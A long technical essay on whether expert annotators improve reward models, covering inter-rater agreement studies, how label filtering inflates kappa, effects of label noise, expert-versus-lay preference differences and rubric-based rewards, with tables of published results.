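Experts agree more on some aspects of a supportive reply than on others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts to rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds, using 21 questions from four rating schemes. The experts' agreement (weighted kappa) had a median of 0.58 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across questions.

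The experts agreed closely on things a reader can point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether the reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Crowdworkers were less reliable than the experts. Three language models agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did, with a median alpha of 0.60 against 0.55, and tended to have trouble with the same questions. People wrote all the replies, so the replies may have varied more in quality than answers from four leading models, which would make agreement easier.

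A much larger set of expert judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians decided whether an answer met a stated criterion, such as whether it sent the user to emergency care when needed. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36.

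Differences between lenient and strict physicians (level noise) accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. That is too high, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about. Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting level noise leaves a little under 60% for pattern and occasion noise.

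Borgohain and Mariathas found that medical uncertainty, as marked by a separate group of physicians, made almost no difference to how often graders disagreed (13.4% of cases with it and 13.2% without). Graders disagreed more often, in 28.0% of cases, when the question was ambiguous or left out information that the doctor would need. This fits a remark by Rater B in the psychiatric study, who had to picture the person receiving each reply and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling the gaps would help but not produce consensus. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own specialty disagreed no less than others, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

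*ClinConsensus* (2026), a later test of Chinese medical models, compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions of the same kind and again finds substantial but uneven agreement. The difficult cases were often plausible answers that only implied something important, such as when to go to hospital or which drugs to avoid. One physician may give credit for the implied advice, while another marks it as absent.

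Professionals outside medicine show similarly limited agreement when they give a single verdict. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by human professionals, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, about the same as the hired labellers who compared summaries in 2020. This figure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so graders who chose win, tie or loss at random would score 56%.

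Agreement was higher for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Some of that difference is automatic, because when nearly every grader prefers the human's work, they will often agree even if they notice different things. As models improve, the answers in a pair become harder to tell apart, so agreement on expert labels is likely to fall even if the experts are as good as before.

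*MKA* (2026), a newer test of professional work, uses the same measure of agreement and reports 99.8%. Three experts checked each piece of work against a list of requirements, which stated the expected figure, the permitted margin or the required format. The designers had kept only the requirements with the highest weights and removed some that the work easily met. The other experts who wrote the list had therefore already made the hard decisions about what mattered and what counted as correct.

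Agreement drops when each grader makes those decisions alone. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own marking schemes before scoring answers to business questions, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Measured agreement among experts therefore depends heavily on how much someone has decided before the judging starts. Experts can be almost perfectly consistent when checking a stated fact and still disagree about whether the whole answer is good.

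### Agreement after filtering

HelpSteer3-Preference reports kappas of 0.86 to 0.90 for its cleaned data, which is unusually high for overall verdicts on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels. They collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. They give no kappa for the original labels.

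Earlier datasets in the series show how much difference such steps make. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after the developers clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest ratings. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped disputed items, by which point they had discarded about half of all the annotations. The clearer guidelines may have produced some real improvement, but the published figures don't separate it from the effect of the filtering.

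The effect of filtering alone, without any new judgments, is easier to see in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The original preference labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs still in dispute raised it to 0.843. Dropping a further 22%, where the labels averaged out to no preference, raised it to 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) keeps all the annotators and finds a kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref.

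Filtering labels can produce high measured agreement even when annotators choose at random. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two answers. Any two of them agree half the time, as expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But at least three of the five always choose the same answer. If a developer keeps only the three labels that agree most for each pair of answers, those three are always identical, and kappa rises to 1.

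| Original split | Share of pairs | Split after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6.25% | 3 to 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 31.25% | 3 to 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 62.5% | 3 to 0 |

Most of these unanimous labels come from pairs on which five people split three to two. The effect is weaker in real data, because some pairs have only three or four labels and a graded scale leaves room for small differences. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference also agreed more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.489 before any filtering.

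This also means that HelpSteer3-Preference cannot show whether specialists agree more than generalists. Kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, where annotators needed no special qualification. If the filter pushes every group's kappa close to the top of the scale, it will hide any differences between the groups in the original labels.

A fairer test is to predict each annotator's label from the other annotators' labels, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does for HelpSteer3. The held-out annotator chose the same side as the others 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preference was strong than when it was weak. Comparing the final labels with the annotations used to produce them gave 100% agreement, which is not evidence of reliability.

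Filtering may still make sense for preparing training data, because disputed pairs can add noise to a reward model's training. Wang and colleagues say that a large disagreement suggests either that the question was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. In the second case, the outlying label may be correct. If four annotators like a confident answer recommending ibuprofen, and a fifth marks it down because the drug can be risky for someone taking lisinopril, the filter keeps three of the four favorable labels and discards the fifth annotator's label.

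## Do reward models trained on expert labels perform better?

A developer can't tell from agreement figures whether expert labels produce a better reward model. To find out, they would have to change who labels the answers and keep everything else the same.

The experiment would start with, say, 10,000 preference pairs from fields such as medicine, law and programming. Experts in the relevant field and generalists would both label every pair, with the same instructions and the same number of labels per pair. The developer would train one reward model on each set of labels, from the same starting model and with the same settings, and repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary by chance. The developer would have to keep the pairs on which the two groups disagree, because the two training sets differ only on those pairs.

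The test would use new pairs with a known right answer, such as programs that pass or fail a hidden set of checks, or diagnoses that a biopsy later confirmed. It would also need many pairs. If one reward model is right on 72% of pairs and the other on 70%, and they choose different answers on a fifth of them, the test needs about 4,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would then train a language model with each reward model and compare the results, since users never see the reward model.

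No published study appears to have compared reward models trained separately on expert and crowdworker labels for the same preference pairs. The public dataset MultiPref would allow this comparison without new labels, because two domain experts and two crowdworkers labelled each of its 10,461 pairs. But the studies that train on it mix the two groups' labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one randomly chosen label for each pair, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turns the labels into a share of votes, and *Diverging Preferences* uses either a combined label or all of them.

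Two studies from 2026 come close in other ways. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) has the right design but compares human labels with AI labels, not expert labels with lay ones. It trained the same model to find relevant accounting rules, once on 1,616 pairs that people had validated and once on 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. On the same 1,326 test items, the model trained on human labels did better for rules that had appeared in training and the one trained on AI labels did better for new rules, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 7,034 preference examples with rubrics that physicians had refined, and their medical model beat much larger ones on a hard set of health questions. This shows that the training worked, but not how much worse the model would have done if lay people had refined the rubrics.

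### Results from HelpSteer3-Preference

The most informative public results come from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on each part of the dataset. Specialists labelled the science and mathematics (STEM), code and multilingual parts, and generalists labelled the general part. Every reward model in the table started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

RM-Bench and JudgeBench both have known answers. RM-Bench includes pairs made by inserting an error into a correct answer, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model preferred the correct answer; guessing would score 50%.

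| Training data | Pairs in dataset | RM-Bench | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 82.1 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 83.9 | 54.8 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 59.5 |

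The STEM-only model scored 1.3 points higher than the general-only model on RM-Bench and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench. The code-only model scored 3.6 points lower than the general-only model on RM-Bench and 2.3 points higher on JudgeBench. Of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, the general, STEM and code models got 244, 241 and 252 right, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Specialist labels also did not help most in the specialists' own field. The STEM-only model had the lowest JudgeBench score for mathematics, and the code-only model had the lowest for coding. The coding section has only 42 pairs, so the code-only model's 54.8% is two pairs behind the general-only model's 59.5%. Still, a developer who had paid experienced engineers for labels would expect the code-only model to have a clear lead.

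Wang and colleagues suggest that the code-only model did badly because the tests measure only whether code is correct, while the instructions also asked annotators to consider comments and coding style. The model's results on RM-Bench fit this explanation. It scored 94.0% on the easy pairs, where the correct answer is also longer or has more formatting, but 52.2% on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. The second score is barely better than guessing. The general-only model scored 90.4% on the easy pairs and 67.5% on the hard ones. The engineers may have judged the code well by the standards in their instructions, but the reward model seems to have learned to favor long, well-presented answers.

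Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all four parts and then left out one part at a time. The full model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. The scores were 77.1% and 70.3% without the STEM part, and 77.2% and 70.3% without the general part. So removing 4,918 specialist pairs had almost the same effect as removing 18,638 general ones. Each specialist pair may have carried more information, but that information was not clearly useful, because removing either part improved the JudgeBench score.

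### What else differed

The cleanest comparison is between the general and STEM parts. Scale AI managed both groups of annotators, both sets of prompts came from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and about 58% of the annotators in each group were in the United States. But the two groups judged different pairs, so nobody knows how the general annotators would have labelled the STEM pairs. Some of the general annotators may well have had science degrees, too, even though the job didn't require them.

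The general part is also nearly four times as large as the STEM part. More data doesn't always help on tests like these. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 pairs from one dataset gave better results on RewardBench than training on 140,000 from another. Wang and colleagues also tested a model trained on the 9,125 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset without the specialist requirements. It scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench, close to the general-only model, with about half as many pairs. Even so, the STEM part might have given better results if it had been as large as the general part, with 18,638 pairs.

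Besides the extra instructions, the code comparison has another problem, which is that its prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection that ends in April 2023. The multilingual part also used ShareGPT prompts, and a different company, Translated, managed its annotators, who more often gave mild preferences. The reward model trained on this part scored highest on RM-Bench, but mainly because length and formatting affected its scores less. The annotators' fluency in languages such as Korean is unlikely to explain that difference. When Wang and colleagues paired a short correct answer with a longer wrong one instead of a short wrong one, the model's win rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, compared with a fall from 84.6% to 59.8% for the model trained on the general, STEM and code parts.

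The dataset also leaves out some of the fields where expert judgment might matter most. The guidelines required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as a question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. The results therefore don't show whether doctors or lawyers make better annotators.

Wang and colleagues also used reward models to train language models, which is a more direct test of their usefulness. The starting model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests. Training with the general, STEM and code reward model raised this to 87.0, compared with 80.7 for an older NVIDIA reward model and 69.8 for the multilingual one. The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score of the three but produced the weakest language model, so a lead of a point or two on RM-Bench is poor evidence that a reward model is useful.

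On WildBench, another test of user requests, the new English reward model's advantage over the older one was mostly in coding, where it led by 4.4 points. In the other four categories, the difference ranged from −0.9 to 1.4 points. The coding gain could be a benefit of hiring engineers, but it may also have come from having any coding labels at all, since the older preference data left out coding prompts.

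### Two older experiments

Researchers have compared expert and crowd labels more directly on other language tasks. For the 2008 paper *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, Rion Snow and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to do simple tasks such as rating how much joy or anger a headline expressed. On the headlines, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. A simple program trained on the workers' averaged ratings also did better for most emotions than one trained on a single expert's. But most adults can tell whether a headline is angry, so the experts knew little that the workers didn't, and averaging removed much of the workers' noise.

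In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) chose a harder task, in which a model had to find the words that described the treatments in reports of clinical trials. Crowdworkers had already labeled nearly 5,000 abstracts. Yang and colleagues hired five people with advanced medical training to label 1,000 random abstracts and the 1,000 that their software predicted would be hardest for crowdworkers. They then trained the same kind of model on each set of labels.

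| Labels | Abstracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, random abstracts | 1,000 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| Crowd, random abstracts | 1,000 | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
| Experts, difficult abstracts | 1,000 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Crowd, difficult abstracts | 1,000 | 83.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| Crowd, all abstracts | about 5,000 | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |

Precision is the share of the text a model marked that was correct, recall is the share of the text it should have marked that it did mark, and F1 combines the two. Training on expert labels for a fifth of the abstracts gave a higher F1 than training on crowd labels for all of them. With equal numbers of abstracts, F1 was higher with expert labels than with crowd labels by 6.5 points for random abstracts and 8.3 points for difficult ones. The crowd-trained models had higher precision but lower recall, which fits Yang and colleagues'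 suspicion that the crowd workers skipped terms they didn't recognise.

The crowd labels were still useful. Using expert labels for the difficult abstracts and crowd labels for the rest raised F1 to 70.3. Choosing the abstracts for expert labels at random gave 68.3.

This is the best direct evidence that expertise can produce a better model. However, the lead over the full set of crowd labels is under two points. Medical experts also labelled the 191 test abstracts, so some of the lead could come from shared labelling habits, such as how many words to include when marking a treatment. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2018 study that found no clear advantage for experts. They suggest that this may be because it used medical students as experts, and that tasks in some earlier research were easier.

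Preference labels contain less information than marked-up text. When an expert highlights a drug name, the model gets exactly what the crowd missed, but an expert's choice of answer B over answer A doesn't include the reason, so the reward model has to infer it. A modern language model may be better at this because it contains far more medical knowledge than the one Yang and colleagues trained. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that current models often judge better than non-expert raters, so only the best human labels still add anything.

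### What are fewer mistakes worth?

Expert labels could improve a reward model by containing fewer mistakes or by reflecting different preferences. If the only benefit were fewer random mistakes, it would probably be small. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random 10% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and a reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

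A developer can make up for random mistakes with more data. If careful annotators choose the better answer with probability ½ + d, and a share ε of the labels is then reversed at random, the observed win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,d$$

The preference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For pairs of similar quality, the number of labels needed to detect it grows by about

$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}$$

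Matching a set of error-free labels takes about 1.6 times as many labels if annotators make random errors 10% of the time, and 2.8 times as many if they make them 20% of the time. So one label from an annotator with a 10% error rate is worth about 1.8 labels from an annotator with a 20% error rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 simulated labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones. The reward models still followed the same overall trend, but the researchers think the models needed more comparisons for the noise to average out.

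Real mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others, which can make a large difference even when two groups have the same overall error rate. If generalists are right 85% of the time on 90 pairs out of 100 and 35% of the time on the other 10, their overall error rate is 20%, the same as that of experts who are right 80% of the time on every pair. But with enough labels for each pair, the experts' majority label will be right on all 100 pairs, while the generalists' will be right on only 90.

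Wu's experiments suggest that labels on the hardest pairs matter a great deal. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences or the 30% with the weakest, as measured by the gap in scores. The smaller reward model's choice changed on 23% of pairs when the clear ones were reversed and on 40% when the weak ones were. Reversing half of all labels at random changed it on only slightly more, 44%. This is an extreme test, since no real group would get every difficult pair wrong, and for near-ties it is often unclear which answer is right. But if expertise mainly helps on difficult pairs, as in Yang and colleagues' study, an overall error rate will understate its value. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports sharp falls in accuracy for models trained with direct preference optimisation when the chance of a reversed label depended on the pair.

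Poor labels can also do harm that doesn't show up in an accuracy score. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed (the two correlations were measured slightly differently). Labels that are right only half the time contain no information, so the reward model relied more on length. Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the chosen answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The chosen answers got worse as the share of reversed labels rose, yet every reward model gave higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. The original labels are not very reliable either. When 50 people compared answers from the same dataset, they agreed with its labels only 56% of the time.

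It is hard to measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flags suspicious labels. The software flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, 39% in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in one based on Reddit votes. HelpSteer's annotators were trained, which may explain part of the difference. But such software flags labels that a model predicts poorly, so it can miss a bias that annotators share and flag a correct label that only a minority of them would give.

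### Experts may prefer different answers

In fiction, experts and ordinary readers can prefer opposite things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

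When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI passage's writing about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. (These percentages are converted from the odds ratios Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 0.13 and 1.82, using the same conversion that links their other odds ratios to their published probabilities.) A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the MFA-trained readers' choices would score the typical AI passage 1.0 below the human one, and a model fitted to the general readers' choices would score it 0.3 above.

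The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08 for writing quality. That could reflect better judgment or shared training in what to admire. These readers had also written the human passages, and although none judged their own work, they may have liked passages that resembled it.

The two groups' preferences were closer when the researchers trained a model on each author's books. The MFA-trained readers then preferred the AI passages for writing quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. So the effect of using expert annotators depends on what they are comparing, and a gap measured on one generation of models may not hold for later ones.

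In other fields the evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that both therapists and general users rated AI answers above answers written by therapists. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), most of the 13 experts preferred one version of each of three survey statements, while 238 members of the public were fairly evenly split. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites research finding that crowdworkers' ratings of summaries do not correlate with experts' ratings.

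Research on translation suggests that such differences may not come from expertise alone. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that crowdworkers' ratings correlated poorly with those of professional translators who marked each error, and that the two groups ranked translation systems quite differently. The translators' error marks also showed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations, which the crowdworkers' ratings did not. But ratings from professional translators who used a simpler method didn't show that gap either, so expertise made a difference only when the translators had to mark each error.

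Developers can also change what a reward model learns to favor by choosing which pairs to keep. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 pairs of summaries and compared the models' scores for other summaries with expert ratings. The model trained on pairs with the highest agreement tracked factual consistency best, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for relevance, meaning the choice of important content. The model trained on pairs with a broad range of agreement had correlations of 0.35 for factual consistency and 0.74 for relevance. This second model was better at predicting annotators' choices on new pairs, but a developer worried about false statements might prefer the first.

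### Testing on labels from the same people

These differences make it easy to design a test that favours either group's reward model. Suppose that experts and generalists prefer different answers on 30% of pairs, and that each group's reward model predicts that group's majority perfectly. On a test labelled by experts, the expert-trained model scores 100% and the other scores 70%. On a test labelled by generalists, the scores are reversed. These results show only that each model learned what its own annotators prefer.

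Testing both reward models on pairs with a known right answer avoids the circularity. The models make the same choice on the 70% of pairs where the groups agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 30%, where exactly one model is right on each pair. The expert-trained model is therefore more accurate if the experts are right on more than half of these disputed pairs. A researcher with a limited budget could identify the disputed pairs first and spend the money on establishing the right answers to those.

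Many tests don't have such an answer. *ResponseRank* compares its reward models with the majority vote of the same MultiPref annotators who supplied the training labels. In *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test for medical models, three general practitioners with four or five years' experience rated answers on accuracy, relevance and four other qualities. A reward model trained on labels from similar doctors would have an advantage there even if both groups of doctors shared a mistaken belief. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model for writing quality that was trained on preferences inferred from edits. Nine professional writers helped to validate the model, which is reasonable if it is meant to please professional writers but can't show whether other readers would like the results.

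RM-Bench and JudgeBench avoid the problem by using answers that are either correct or incorrect, but this limits what they can measure. An engineer may be right that uncommented code will cause trouble in a year, but neither test gives credit for that judgment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators can legitimately prefer different answers, and that the finished language model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's work.

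## Should experts give an overall verdict or rate the parts?

Professional translators captured the gap between human and machine translation only when they marked each error. A 1972 medical study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn found an even sharper difference between judging the parts and judging the whole. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They each rated nine features of every biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had lived.

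*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that pathologists' overall ratings had virtually no correlation with survival. For some of the ratings, patients rated worse lived slightly longer. But a formula based on the pathologists' ratings of nine individual features modestly predicted survival.

The comparison somewhat favored the formula, because Einhorn fitted its weights to the survival times, while the pathologists were rating severity. How long a patient lives also depends on things a biopsy can't show. Still, the pathologists' first nine ratings contained useful information that was missing from their tenth. The formula couldn't have replaced the pathologists, because it needed ratings from someone who could read a biopsy.

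Dawes cites the study to support his view that experts choose cues well but combine them badly. His example is two graduate school applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a strength on one measure should offset a weakness on the other, but few know by how much. An annotator has the same difficulty when one answer contains an extra warning and the other is easier to read.

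### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, experts decide what to look for and a formula combines the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric "analytic" if it scores several qualities separately and "atomic" if each item is a yes-or-no question. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is atomic. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 items for its 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten per conversation.

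Turning such a rubric into a reward takes four steps:

1. An expert reads the prompt and writes items that a good answer should meet, plus some that describe serious errors.
2. The expert gives each item a weight, which is negative for an error.
3. The language model in training writes an answer, and a second model, the grader, marks each item as met or not.
4. A formula adds the weights of the items the answer met and divides by the highest possible total.

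In symbols, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The grader and the formula together take the place of a reward model trained on preference pairs.

Suppose a pharmacist writes four items for the question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril.

| Item | Weight | Confident answer | Clumsy warning |
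|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | 4 | No | Yes |
| States that the combination can strain the kidneys | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language throughout | 2 | Yes | No |
| Calls the combination safe without any warning | −5 | Yes | No |
| Total | | −3 | 8 |
| Reward (total divided by 10) | | −0.3 | 0.8 |

An answer that gave both warnings in plain language would score 1, so training can push the model towards an answer better than either of these two. A preference label would have recorded only that the second answer was better than the first.

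The pharmacist has written the fact into the item, so the grader, unlike a reward model trained on the pharmacist's preferences, needs no pharmacology to check whether an answer contains the warning.

Negative weights can push a score above its maximum if the score is divided by the sum of all the weights, as it is in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With the weights in the table, that sum is 5, and the clumsy warning would score 1.6 out of 1. The paper avoids this by giving positive weights to errors, or "pitfalls", and wording each one as something to avoid, but not all of its published examples follow this rule. A pitfall for a science question says that the answer must not make a certain mistake, while one for a medical question describes the mistake itself, failing to mention the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. If both items had the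 same sign, one of them would reward the wrong behaviour.

### Rubrics against overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B) on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In one version, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10. In another, it used a rubric written for that prompt to give its rating. They ran each version with and without a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. They gave the reference answer to the grader in the first version and to the model that wrote the rubrics in the second. The table gives the trained models' scores on HealthBench.

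| Grader's method | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, given a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points on their own, and together they added 12. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%. So in this experiment, expert answers were more useful for judging other answers than for imitation.

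The overall ratings came from a model, so the table doesn't show that a doctor would judge better with a rubric. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on them. A separate experiment on science questions suggests that this advantage doesn't explain all of the benefit. Training with rubrics beat training with simple ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers.

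In the bottom row of the table, the grader still made the final judgment. When Gunjal and colleagues had it mark each item separately and added up the marks with fixed weights, the results were generally a little worse. They set the weights by hand (1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls), and better weights might have improved the results. As with structured professional judgment of violence risk, much of the benefit seems to come from naming the parts, whether the rater or a formula combines them.

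The exact weights mattered little, which fits Dawes's results for equal weights. Removing the labels for importance raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls added nothing because anticipating the most important errors is hard for a model and often needs an expert. The inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

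A poor rubric can be worse than none. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested a judge model on three standard collections of preference pairs. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% when it compared the answers directly and 78.5% when it first wrote its own rubric for each prompt. Self-written rubrics tend to list general virtues, such as clarity and completeness, that many good and bad answers share. Following such a list can make the judge miss a difference it would otherwise have detected.

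*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of judgment. Its reward combines a rubric score, a separate overall rating and, where possible, the share of requirements, such as word limits, that a program confirms were met. With this method, one judge model's score on RewardBench 2, a test with known preferences, rose from 66.3% to 78.1%, and a stronger judge's rose from 80.0% to 85.1%. Four language models trained with the combined reward gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five tests. However, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so some of the judges' improvement may have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

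### Who should write the rubric?

The largest advantage for human-written rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no items without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the items they agreed on. Judge models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each of four judges chose the better answer.

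| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two items picked at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

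One user asked for code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software tools, and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. Another user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate. Writing the human items took some thought about what the user was really asking, but no specialist knowledge.

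Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. That explains why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric, and it means the gap would be smaller on ordinary pairs.

A model can nearly close this gap if it learns from human preferences. Sun and colleagues gave a model the preference pairs in HelpSteer3 and had it propose items that distinguished the better answer from the worse one, which produced a bank of about 1,000 items. A small network learned which items suited each prompt and how much weight to give each one. The process then focused on pairs that the current items got wrong or only just got right. On RubricBench, the same judge scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the six most relevant items from the bank, and 83.1% with human rubrics.

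So a rubric can still be built from experts who give only overall verdicts. But RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, and although Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, the learned items could still reflect the same annotators' preferences. Human rubrics were also still clearly better on safety questions, at 92.5% against 83.8%.

The learned weights mattered much more here than in the HealthBench experiment. When the six chosen items counted equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. An expert writing items for one prompt can leave out anything irrelevant, but items from a general bank may overlap or fit the prompt poorly, so their weights matter more.

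The judge reached different verdicts with the learned and human rubrics on 27% of pairs, and each rubric led to the right verdict on about half of those. In one case, a user had asked for help polishing a personal statement. The judge preferred a neat list of suggestions when using the learned rubric. With the human rubric, it preferred the answer that rewrote the statement, because one item called for a rewrite. In another case, the human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose an email that covered subjects the user hadn't mentioned. It correctly chose the shorter email when using the learned rubric.

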